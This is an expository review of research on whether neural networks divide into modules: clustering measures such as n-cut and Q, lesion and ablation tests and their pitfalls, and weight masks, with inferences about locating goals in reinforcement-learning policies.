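Dropout may increase measured modularity by making units redundant rather than by separating functions. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, expected dropout to spread each function over many units and so reduce modularity. They trained 249 usable digit classifiers, measured how similar the units in each layer were, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Dropout increased Q more than either weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. The units within a group had become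 near-copies of each other, perhaps because this let one replace another when dropout switched it off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain dropout's effect in the weight graph.

Networks can be much more clusterable than ordinary training makes them. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned hidden units to ten groups before training, strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. After normal training and pruning, digit classifiers that started this way had an average n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy (98.3% versus 98.4%). The task therefore did not require such densely connected networks. The method worked much less well for convolutional networks.

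Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, also found highly entangled clusters in networks that had received no special training. They added a term to the training objective that penalizes interaction between clusters. The resulting networks used smaller circuits (the sets of parts that produce particular outputs), but Golechha and colleagues report no increase in task specialization.

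### Weaknesses of the measure

Two networks can compute the same function and have different n-cuts. This can happen with ReLU units, a common type of unit that replaces negative sums with zero. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large. If we then divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same signals as before, but the graph's edge weights have changed.

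Rescaling a unit can change the n-cut substantially. In a chain of four units with a weight of 2 on each of the three connections, dividing the chain in the middle gives an n-cut of 2/6 + 2/6, or about 0.67. Rescaling the second unit by 10 changes the weights to 20, 0.2 and 2, which reduces the n-cut of the same division to about 0.05.

Filan and colleagues noticed this problem when they trained networks with a penalty for a high n-cut, because training could have reduced the penalty by rescaling units without making the network more modular. They therefore rescaled every hidden unit after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and constant added up to 2. They did not do this for their other networks. Ordinary training does not penalize a high n-cut, so there is no particular reason to expect it to rescale units in this way, but the scores of those networks still depend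 partly on an arbitrary scale. Shuffling does not cancel the effect, because it spreads one unit's unusually large weights over a whole layer.

Another weakness of n-cut is that a small group with no connections to the rest of the network adds nothing to the score. If a network has eleven isolated pairs of units, the algorithm can use them as eleven of its twelve groups and put everything else in the twelfth. The n-cut is then zero even if the rest of the network has no modular structure. Filan and colleagues sometimes found nearly zero n-cuts with an L2 penalty, and retrained those networks until the score was well above zero. This removed misleading results, but selecting networks by the score under study is risky. They could have avoided this selection by setting the tiny groups aside and scoring the rest. The same problem may explain why the shuffles of the L1 networks scored only 2.72,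 since randomly placing a few large weights can create many nearly isolated groups.

The results also depend on k, the number of groups. Filan and colleagues repeated some experiments on pruned networks with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups. The results with 4, 7 or 10 groups resembled those with 12, but with 2 groups none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. They conjecture that their findings hold for any number of groups that is not too small.

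A likely reason for the exception is that the best division into two groups separates early layers from late ones, and so reflects only the order of the layers. These networks have five sets of connections between layers. If each set had the same total weight, splitting the network at the third would give an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Shuffling within layers would not change this, because it leaves each set's total weight the same. The measured n-cuts for two groups were between 0.31 and 0.33, and the values for the shuffles were almost the same. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports a related problem with the Louvain algorithm, a fast search for high Q, whose groups spanned too few layers.

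The graph also leaves out information that affects what the network computes, such as biases. A ReLU unit with a large negative bias may never activate, but its connections still count in full.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of modularity that would settle how to correct these faults. Lange and colleagues call defining and measuring it an open problem. They point out that Q's definition of chance comes from random graph theory and may not suit groups of units with similar functions. They also grouped the same units in two ways, by how they respond to inputs and by how they affect outputs. The two groupings agreed very little, although either is a reasonable way to describe function. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley thesis, argues that modules must have some functional relevance to help people understand a network. Lesion tests, the subject of the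 next section, check whether clusters in the weight graph are functionally relevant.

### Noise that produces modular connections

The earlier example with sum and difference units showed that a network can solve two independent tasks without separating them in its weights. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) investigated what would make training produce the separated solution. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output had to be a different non-linear function of one input, so the ideal solution was four unconnected channels.

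During training, they added random noise to the hidden units' activations. For a unit with activation h, the variance of the noise was proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0 (additive noise), the variance does not depend on the activation. With α = 1, which they call Poisson noise, the variance is proportional to |h|, as it is in some biological neurons. With α = 2 (multiplicative noise), the standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

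To detect modules, Qian and colleagues clustered the units in each layer separately by the similarity of their incoming weights. They first scaled each unit's incoming weights to a standard length, which removes part of the rescaling problem. Four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump toward one, indicate four modules. Networks trained without noise or with additive noise had no such structure. Poisson noise, multiplicative noise and dropout each produced four clear modules. The dropout result fits the theory because the variance dropout causes also grows with the square of the activation.

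The difference follows from how noise affects the error. In a network with one hidden layer, noise of strength σ increases the expected squared error by

ΔL = σ² Σ w² |h|^α,

where the sum covers every connection from a hidden unit to an output, w is its weight, and h is the activation of the hidden unit. When α = 0 the activations disappear from the formula, and what remains is an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights. Mixing the channels by rotating the hidden activations does not change this penalty, so additive noise gives training no reason to keep them apart.

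When α is greater than zero, the penalty depends on how active each unit is, but this is still not always enough to produce modules. For example, with multiplicative noise, the total added error of the sum and difference units is σ²(x² + y²), the same as for two units that carry x and y separately. Qian and colleagues found that a trained linear network also remained unmodular under multiplicative noise. Modules appeared with leaky ReLU units, whose response changes slope at zero but keeps growing for large inputs. Units whose output levels off gave less modular networks.

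Noise also makes learning harder. As its strength rose, the networks became more modular but less accurate. Qian and colleagues therefore turned the formula into a penalty that needs no noise, which they call the weighted-activity regularizer:

L_WA = Σ w² h².

The sum now covers the outgoing connections of the units in every layer. This penalty produced four modules by itself, while an L2 penalty did not. Penalizing activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because a unit with almost no outgoing weight receives almost no penalty and can become active again if it is useful.

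Networks trained with the regularizer could learn separate functions even when the inputs or outputs were mixed. When the task required combining two inputs before applying the four functions, the networks did the mixing in the first layer. They did it in the last layer when the task required combining two outputs afterward. In both cases, the channels stayed separate in the other layers. Clustering the weights can therefore reveal a separation in some layers that a single division of the whole network might miss.

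The number of training examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. Qian and colleagues explain that the network has to learn from examples which inputs do not affect each output, and the number of possible input combinations grows exponentially. Every input varied independently in their task. A policy with a fixed target has a goal that never varies, so this experiment gives little reason to expect noise to separate the goal from the skills.

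Qian and colleagues measured two benefits of modularity. In the first experiment, they trained networks without noise, then tested them with multiplicative noise. When there was enough training data for modules to form, the weighted-activity networks made smaller errors than networks with an L2 penalty. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs on an output normally cancel, but noise makes the cancellation inexact.

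The second benefit was generalization to new combinations of inputs, but the researchers had built modules into those networks. One such network learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in two opposite quarters of a disc. Its error in the other two quarters was nearly as low as in the training region, while a fully connected network did much worse there. These networks used ordinary weight decay, so the result supports building modules into a network when its task is known to be modular, but does not show that the regularizer would give the same improvement.

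## Testing whether clusters of units have separate functions

Clusters in the weight graph show how a network is wired, but the units in a cluster may not share a function. To test whether they do, Hod and colleagues lesioned the clusters of trained image classifiers one at a time.

### From clusters to lesions

Hod and colleagues clustered each network using two kinds of graph. In one, the edges are the absolute weights, as before. In the other, the edge between two units is the squared correlation of their activations over a set of images, so it can join units in distant layers. With each graph, they clustered the whole network at once and, separately, each layer together with its neighbors. This gave four clusterings of every network, with 16 clusters in the smaller networks and 32 in those trained on ImageNet.

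A cluster found in the whole network usually spans several layers. Because early and late layers represent different things, Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. From here on, "cluster" means one of these single-layer pieces. The researchers lesioned each cluster by setting all weights into and out of it to zero, then did the same to 19 random groups of units of the same size in the same layer.

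Hod and colleagues tested clusters for two properties, importance and coherence. Importance is the drop in the network's overall accuracy after the lesion. Coherence is the extent to which the units in a cluster work on something in common. To measure coherence by lesion, they computed the drop in accuracy for each class of image and subtracted the smallest drop from the largest. If a lesion lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on cats and 2 on trucks, this range is at least 38, but if it lowers accuracy by 20 points on every class, the range is zero.

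These measures are based on an ideal modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary and exactly one group of units performs each sub-task. Removing any group would reduce the network's accuracy, and the loss should be concentrated on inputs that need that group's sub-task.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Each cluster has a rank among its 19 random groups. There are 20 possible ranks, which Hod and colleagues convert to percentiles from 0.025, when the cluster scores higher than all the random groups, to 0.975, when it scores lower than all of them. Even an arbitrary cluster has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, so they combine the percentiles p₁ to pₙ of all n clusters in the Fisher statistic:

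F = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

A cluster ranked first contributes 3.69 to this average, and one ranked last contributes 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98.

The effect measure compares the sizes of scores instead of their ranks. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ) over all clusters, where x is a cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. Each term is 0 if lesioning the cluster has no effect, 1 if the cluster's score equals the random mean, and close to 2 if its score is far above that mean.

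The following results are for clusters found in the weights of the whole network:

| Network and images | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
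| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

In all five designs, unusually many clusters were important. The effect was clearest in VGG-16, where an effect measure of 1.21 means that a cluster does about 1.5 times as much damage as a random group. But VGG-16's Fisher statistic for the class range is only 0.49, so the damage was spread more evenly over the classes than with random groups. These clusters contribute to recognizing many kinds of object, and their importance doesn't show that each specializes in its own class.

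The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are an exception, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12 for the class range. The statistic hardly changed when Hod and colleagues used 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. It fell to 1.13 in networks trained without dropout and an L2 penalty, and to about 1 when they clustered by activations. The class-specific damage therefore depended on the training method and the choice of graph.

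### Why the two scores can disagree

Suppose a network has ten clusters. Four do three times the average damage of their random groups and rank first, while the other six do no damage and rank last. The Fisher statistic is (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10, or about 1.5, well above 0.98. The effect measure is (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 0)/10 = 0.6. The accuracy results for the CIFAR-10 networks, 1.50 and 0.68, fit this pattern. Because the logarithm gives much more weight to clusters near the top of the ranking, a few important clusters can produce a high Fisher statistic even when most clusters do little damage.

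Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because the clustering has found some specialized groups. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing which groups to examine more closely, but it is weaker evidence that the whole network divides into specialized parts.

An effect measure below 1 is not good evidence that clusters are less important than random groups, because random groups can also score below 1. If half of the random groups do no damage and half do twice the average, their terms are 0 and 4/3, with a mean of 0.67. Uneven damage lowers the effect measure whatever the clusters do, so values above 1, such as VGG-16's, are more informative.

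Uneven damage probably also explains how the CIFAR-10 networks can have a Fisher statistic of 2.12 but an effect measure of 0.41. Every cluster that came first has a term greater than 1 in the effect measure, so at most about 41% of the clusters can have come first, and these would account for only about 1.5 of the 2.12. The rest could come from clusters that outranked most of their random groups but fell far below the mean because one or two groups had very high scores.

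Redundancy is another possible reason for high importance. Clustering tends to group near-copies of units, so removing a cluster can remove every copy of some information, while removing a random group usually leaves some copies in place. Hod and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 networks with versions trained without dropout or the L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies. Without them, the Fisher statistic for accuracy fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for whole-network weight clusters but rose from 1.56 to 1.76 for layer-by-layer activation clusters. Redundancy may contribute, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

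### What drives a cluster and what it affects

Hod and colleagues also measured coherence without lesions. They used gradient steps to create an image that excited all the units in a cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, the units probably respond to related features. By this measure the clusters were reliably coherent. In the CIFAR-10 networks, activation clusters had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, and effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38. The coherence of activation clusters is partly to be expected, because the clustering method groups units that respond together.

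In a simpler example, networks trained on the digit-sum task described earlier, almost all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one of the two digits, and did so more clearly than random groups of units.

The clusters therefore had more in common in what excited them than in which classes they affected. Lange and colleagues studied this difference directly. They call measures of what drives a unit upstream and measures of what it affects downstream. Their upstream measures include the covariance of two units i and j:

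S = |average of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)|,

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i for one image, h̄ᵢ is its mean, and the average covers all images. The other upstream measure asks whether changes to the same pixels affect both units. One downstream measure asks whether changes to the two units affect the same outputs. The other uses the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the network's error. This is large when the effect of one unit on the error depends strongly on the activation of the other.

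Two units can have unrelated activations but the same effect on the output, or the reverse. Suppose one unit carries x, another carries y, and the network outputs x + y. If x and y vary independently, the units have zero covariance, but they affect the output identically. If both units carry x and each feeds a different output, they are identical upstream but share no downstream effect.

Lange and colleagues used each measure in a raw and a rescaled form, which gave eight ways to cluster the units in each layer of their digit classifiers. They had expected all eight to give similar results. Clusters from different upstream measures usually agreed, as did clusters from different downstream measures, so the mismatch mentioned earlier was between upstream and downstream clusters.

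This gap was already present in 500 untrained networks and was only slightly smaller in trained ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was also present before training, so downstream clusters need to be compared with those in an untrained network as a null model. Dropout made units into near-copies of each other and increased Q, an effect that was especially clear in the upstream measures. Lange and colleagues note that this increase has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. They also acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, so the gap might be smaller in networks trained on a task that has one.

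These experiments did not include policies, but they suggest that a goal is easier to see in units' downstream effects than in their upstream responses. Units that respond to coins could have similar upstream responses in an agent that seeks coins and an agent that avoids them, but they must affect behavior differently.

The difference is greatest when the goal never changes. A unit with constant activation has zero covariance with every other unit. Clustering by covariance could therefore group the units that track the positions p₁ and p₂ from the earlier example, but not a unit that held the constant g₁.

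A downstream measure based on the policy's immediate outputs could still miss the boundary between goal and capability. It would group together units that favor moving right, whether they do so because the target is on the right or because a wall blocks the left. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to group units by their effects on which target the policy selects and how competently it reaches that target.

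### How much separation in structure is enough

Hod and colleagues looked for groups in networks that were already trained. Béna and Goodman instead fixed two groups in advance and varied the fraction p of possible connections between them. Their task, described earlier, lets each module recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit. In the published experiments, each module had 25 units with recurrent connections, which carry activity from one time step to the next. They measured specialization in three ways:

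- Probing trains a new network to name one of the digits from the activity of a single module.
- Ablation trains an output layer to name the digits from both modules, then silences one module and measures the loss of accuracy.
- Correlation measures how similar a module's activity remains when one digit stays the same and the other changes.

Each method gives a number M(m, k) for the link between module m and digit k. Béna and Goodman rescale it to (M − b)/(1 − b), where b is the value expected with no link. A module's specialization is its rescaled score for one digit minus its rescaled score for the other, and the network's specialization is half the difference between the two modules' values.

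For example, suppose probing identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50, and the module's specialization is 0.44. If the other module shows the reverse pattern, its value is −0.44 and the network scores 0.44. A network with a perfect division of labor would score 1.

All three measures of specialization stayed low even when the modularity score Q was above 0.4, then rose sharply as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. In Béna and Goodman's earlier experiments, with 100 units per module, two of three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. At that level, less than 1% of the possible connections between modules are present, but that can still be up to 100 in each direction for a task that needs only one bit to pass between modules. The third measure, based on weight masks,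 rose earlier but did not increase much until Q was about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could therefore have little or no specialization.

The clusters in ordinary trained networks are much less separate. The earlier n-cut of 8.35 for digit classifiers trained with pruning and dropout would give a Q of about 0.22 if the 12 groups had equal volumes. That is about a quarter of the maximum for 12 groups, whereas a Q of 0.35 is 70% of the maximum for two groups. The comparison is rough because the networks and tasks differ, but it gives little reason to expect such clusters to have separate functions.

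Béna and Goodman found that specialization depended on more than the number of connections. It fell when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then helped predict the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets. When both modules received both images, they specialized only if each module was too small to recognize both. If policies behave similarly, training with the target always beside the same landmark, as in CoinRun, would do little to separate the units that handle the target from those that handle the landmark.

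In some networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident module determined the answer. Often one module made all the decisions. It needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman point out that a split between a module that decides and one that supplies context is arguably a specialization too, but their metrics missed this split because they measured only specialization by digit. A test that covered only different routes or different objects could likewise miss a division between choosing a target and finding a route.

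Specialization also changed over time. With many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize on it. Part of a policy with memory could therefore have a distinct function at the start of an episode and lose it a few steps later. Averaging over the whole episode would hide this change.

### How ablation can mislead

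The effect of a lesion depends on what replaces the missing activity. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the activity from another, randomly chosen input. Suppose a unit always has an activation of 5, and the next unit has a bias of −5 that cancels it. The constant activation carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero could silence the next unit and damage the network. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the unit's average activation is also 5.

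Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared these methods in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Every layer in such a network adds its output to a running total. A normalization step divides this total by a measure of its size before the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. Removing one contribution often makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

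Rushing and Nanda tested this on a single attention head, one of several parallel parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Among the tokens for which the head contributed most to the correct answer, zero ablation reduced the divisor for all of them, mean ablation for 98.75% and resample ablation for 90.66%. Zero ablation of another head could even raise the correct token's score when that head had been contributing to it, so a lesion can make a useful part look harmful.

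Mean and resample ablation can miss a unit that encodes the goal if the goal is the same in every episode. The unit's average activity then encodes that goal, as does its activity in any other episode, so replacing its activity with either leaves the goal in place. Zero ablation could reveal the unit's role, but it could also do damage merely by removing a constant that later layers rely on. If selection falls while competence stays high, a lost goal is the more likely explanation, because a general disturbance should affect competence too.

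Lesioning a part that only passes signals on can also greatly damage a network's performance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a lesion's total effect, which includes every change it causes in later layers, from its direct effect, which is measured with the other parts held at their original values. In the language model it studied, lesions to early layers had large total effects on the final scores but almost no direct effects, which means those layers mattered because of what later layers did with their output.

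In a policy, a channel might carry the chosen destination to the layers that find the route. Removing this channel would eliminate the agent's preference for its target, just as removing g₁ and g₂ would, even though the choice happens earlier in the network. Comparing the channel with random groups from the same layer would not distinguish the two cases. The experimenter would have to trace what sets the channel's activity.

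Later layers may also compensate for a lesion, which can make an important part look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it less. For lesions in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which other researchers had suggested as the cause of such backup behavior.

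Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after lesions to single heads too, in models of several families and sizes and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The normalization step may account for about 30% of the repair, so some of it requires no backup part.

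Some of what looks like repair after a layer is removed may be the next layer no longer correcting for it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other during normal operation in five of the seven families of language models they studied. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. The pattern was absent before training and developed gradually. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer should therefore also remove part of the next layer's opposition to it, which would reduce the measured damage.

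These three studies used language models, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for policies. But a policy with similar backup could keep its preference for a target after losing the part that normally sets it. McGrath and colleagues advise examining both the final output and how later parts change after a lesion. Experimenters can also remove the suspected backup at the same time. If selection stays at 0.90 after either lesion alone but falls to 0.50 after both, with competence unchanged, each part can maintain the preference without the other.

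## Finding the weights that serve one task

Hod and colleagues started with groups of units and tested what each group did. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a task and learned weight masks to find the weights that the network needs for it. They searched among weights instead of units because two computations can pass through the same unit while using different weights, in which case they considered the unit little more than a wire.

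### Learning a mask

The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply. Give each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. At each training step, choose at random which weights to keep, set the others to zero, and measure the error on the subtask.
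4. Adjust the values of l to reduce this error plus a penalty, αΣl, which makes it costly to keep a weight.
5. After training, keep every weight with a probability above 0.5 and remove the rest.

Step 4 needs to know how a small change in l would affect the error, but a weight is either kept or removed, with nothing in between. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

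s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ).

They keep the weight if s is above 0.5. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply s moves toward 0 or 1. The network runs with the all-or-nothing choice, while the gradient calculation uses s, which changes smoothly with l.

This procedure keeps each weight with probability σ(l). It keeps a weight when s exceeds 0.5, which happens when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ. For example, if eˡ is 9, the average of U₂⁹ is 1/10, so the procedure keeps the weight 90% of the time, which matches σ(l) = 0.9.

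If the penalty size α is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and makes two subtasks appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until performance starts to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

### Measuring specialization and reuse

Csordás and colleagues use masks to study two properties, specialization and reuse. A network specializes if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses weights if it uses the same ones whenever it performs the same function.

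Two ratios measure the overlap between two masks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number in both by the size of the smaller mask. If addition uses 100 weights, multiplication uses 380, and 80 of these are the same, IoU is 80/400 = 0.2 and IoMin is 80/100 = 0.8. IoU is low partly because the masks differ in size, but IoMin is high because multiplication also uses most of the addition weights.

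Overlap is hard to interpret because it is unclear how much to expect, and networks that are too small for their task tend to share more weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on accuracy. They test each mask on both subtasks, then invert it, which removes the weights it kept and restores the others. If a mask contains a separate module for addition, the network should fail at addition but still multiply correctly when the mask is inverted. This test works only when the two modules share few weights. In the example above, inverting the multiplication mask would also remove 80 of the 100 addition weights.

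### Networks specialize but do not reuse

In their first experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested specialization in a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Each network received two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and had to give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units.

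In both networks, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Each mask scored 100% on its own operation and no more than 3% on the other. With the addition mask, the feedforward network usually added even when the signal specified multiplication. The LSTM more often gave an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests its two operations were less separate.

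The second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights when they perform the same operation twice. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both. The table gives the networks' accuracy after inversion in both experiments.

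| Tasks | Weights removed | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add / multiply | Addition | 13% / 69% | 2% / 6% |
| Add / multiply | Multiplication | 20% / 17% | 1% / 2% |
| Pair 1 / pair 2 | Pair 1 | 20% / 94% | 2% / 100% |
| Pair 1 / pair 2 | Pair 2 | 92% / 21% | 99% / 2% |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. The feedforward network could still multiply fairly well without its addition weights, but it could do neither operation well without its multiplication weights. The LSTM failed at both operations whichever set of weights was removed.

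The two additions separated much more clearly even though they are the same function, so the networks had learned to add twice. The two parts are doubly dissociated but do the same job on different inputs, so a double dissociation alone does not show that two parts have different kinds of function. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

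To check that their method could detect reuse, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The two pairs' masks then shared almost all their hidden weights. In another check, they removed only the hidden weights that one pair's mask had kept, leaving the input and output layers intact. Accuracy was still around 90% on both pairs, so the hidden layers contained other weights that could do the same addition. A mask therefore finds a sufficient set of weights, but not necessarily the only one.

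Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse weights because routing information is difficult. To use a single adder for both pairs of numbers, a network must bring each pair to it in the same format and send each answer to the correct output, but the weights that move the information also transform it. The same difficulty appeared when a network learned to recognize digits whose pixels had been scrambled differently for each task. The network could have reused its later layers by learning a new first layer to undo each scrambling, but it shared fewer than 20% of the weights while free weights remained.

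Image classifiers gave more evidence of specialization. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, while keeping the output connections for that class. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. The masked network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. This method showed clearer specialization than lesioning clusters of units usually did.

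SCAN, an artificial language task, tests whether networks reuse rules. The network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in the training examples, while other verbs also appear in combination with other words. The test examples then combine "jump" with other words. Ordinary networks do badly on these combinations, but they might have learned the rules without learning that "jump" is a verb like the others.

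To rule this out as the only cause, Csordás and colleagues first trained the networks on examples of every kind, including combinations with "jump", and then trained masks on the restricted examples. If a network used one rule for "twice" with every verb, the mask should have kept that rule, because the restricted examples still used "twice" with other verbs. But the masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from the restricted examples. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the JUMP action. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule.

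The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and a separate connection that applies it to "jump". The restricted examples never require that connection, so the penalty could remove it and leave the rule intact. The result shows that some weights serve only combinations with "jump", but not that the whole solution lacks reusable parts.

### Whether a mask finds a function or creates it

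A mask may create a function that the original network did not have. Suppose an output unit receives x and y, each with a weight of 1, and computes x + y. Removing the weight on y makes the unit output x, even though the original network never performed this as a separate task. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks, so a search has many ways to create a new function.

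The success of masks in random networks, mentioned earlier, confirms that this can happen. Csordás and colleagues discuss one such result, from Zhou and colleagues (2019).

Csordás and colleagues tested for this by applying a trained mask to only the earlier or only the later layers. If the mask had changed how the network worked, the masked layers should no longer have been compatible with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was masking the early layers of a very large feedforward network on the double-addition task. A smaller version did not show the same drop, so the large network may have combined several redundant pathways, some of which the mask cut in half.

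This control addresses only part of the objection. In the x + y example, a later layer that can use x + y can often use x too, so the masked and unmasked layers would be compatible even though the mask had created a new function. Training the mask on examples from the network's original task makes it somewhat less likely to create a new function, since the easiest way to do well is usually to keep weights that already perform that task.

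Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, compared masks in trained and random networks. They trained networks to find the odd one out of four examples according to a rule with two conditions. In one task, three pictures had one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke one or both conditions. They trained a mask for one condition, then tested it on pictures that broke only that condition and on pictures that broke only the other. They then ran the same test on the network with the mask's weights removed. If the network handles the conditions separately, the mask should do better on its own condition, and the network without those weights should do better on the other.

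Many, but not all, of the trained image and language networks fit this pattern. Some image networks trained on the number of shapes and whether they touched had a separable subnetwork for contact, while number appeared to be spread more widely. Language networks separated the conditions more reliably when they started from pretrained weights, but pretraining did not help image networks.

Masks also found subnetworks in random networks that could detect one condition and not the other. But removing these subnetworks reduced the random image networks to chance on both conditions, and often improved the random language networks on the condition whose subnetwork was gone. Three sets of results from trained networks, including those for number, did not differ significantly from the results for random networks. Lepori and colleagues' findings are good reason to treat ablation as much stronger evidence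 than a mask's own accuracy, and to compare both with an untrained network, as Béna and Goodman did with their masks.

### Masks in a policy with several targets

These experiments did not involve agents, so applying their results to a policy is an inference. Suppose a policy has learned to reach either a red or a blue object, and an input specifies which one. It might use the same navigation weights for both targets and only a few others to choose between them, or it might have learned a separate set of navigation weights for each target.

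The arithmetic experiments partly support both possibilities. The policy uses the same observation inputs and action outputs for both targets, and having the same inputs and outputs favored sharing in the first experiment. But if the positions of the red and blue objects reach the later layers through different units, the policy may have the same routing problem as the network that learned addition twice.

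If navigation needs 1,000 weights and each target needs another 20, a policy that uses the same navigation weights for both targets has red and blue masks with an IoU of 1,000/1,040, or about 0.96. If the policy learns everything separately for each target, the IoU is 0. In the first case, inverting the red mask would also remove navigation, so a better test is to remove only the weights that the red mask keeps and the blue mask does not. If the agent still reaches objects efficiently but no longer prefers red ones when red is the target, those weights affect which object it chooses but not its ability to navigate. If the policy learned navigation twice, removing the red-only weights should impair navigation when the target is red but not when it is blue.

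In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained masks on two multi-task reinforcement-learning agents. One agent collected red, blue, purple or gray objects in the simple gridworld MiniGrid. The other steered a simulated underwater vehicle toward a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus. Each target had its own input, which was 1 when that target was selected and 0 otherwise. The networks estimated the value of each action instead of giving probabilities, and each mask was trained so that the masked network reproduced those estimates for one target.

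Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished between targets, and about 85% of those connected the target inputs to the first hidden layer. This is consistent with the network sharing most of its navigation weights across targets and using a small remainder for specific targets. In MiniGrid, most masked networks did best on the target they were masked for, although the one for the blue target was less consistent.

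The 85% figure is less informative than it seems. When the target is red, the blue input is always 0, so the penalty can remove its weights without changing the output. The masks would therefore differ in these weights whatever the rest of the network had learned. The remaining 15% of the target-specific weights, about 0.2% of all weights, are better evidence of how the network separates its targets internally.

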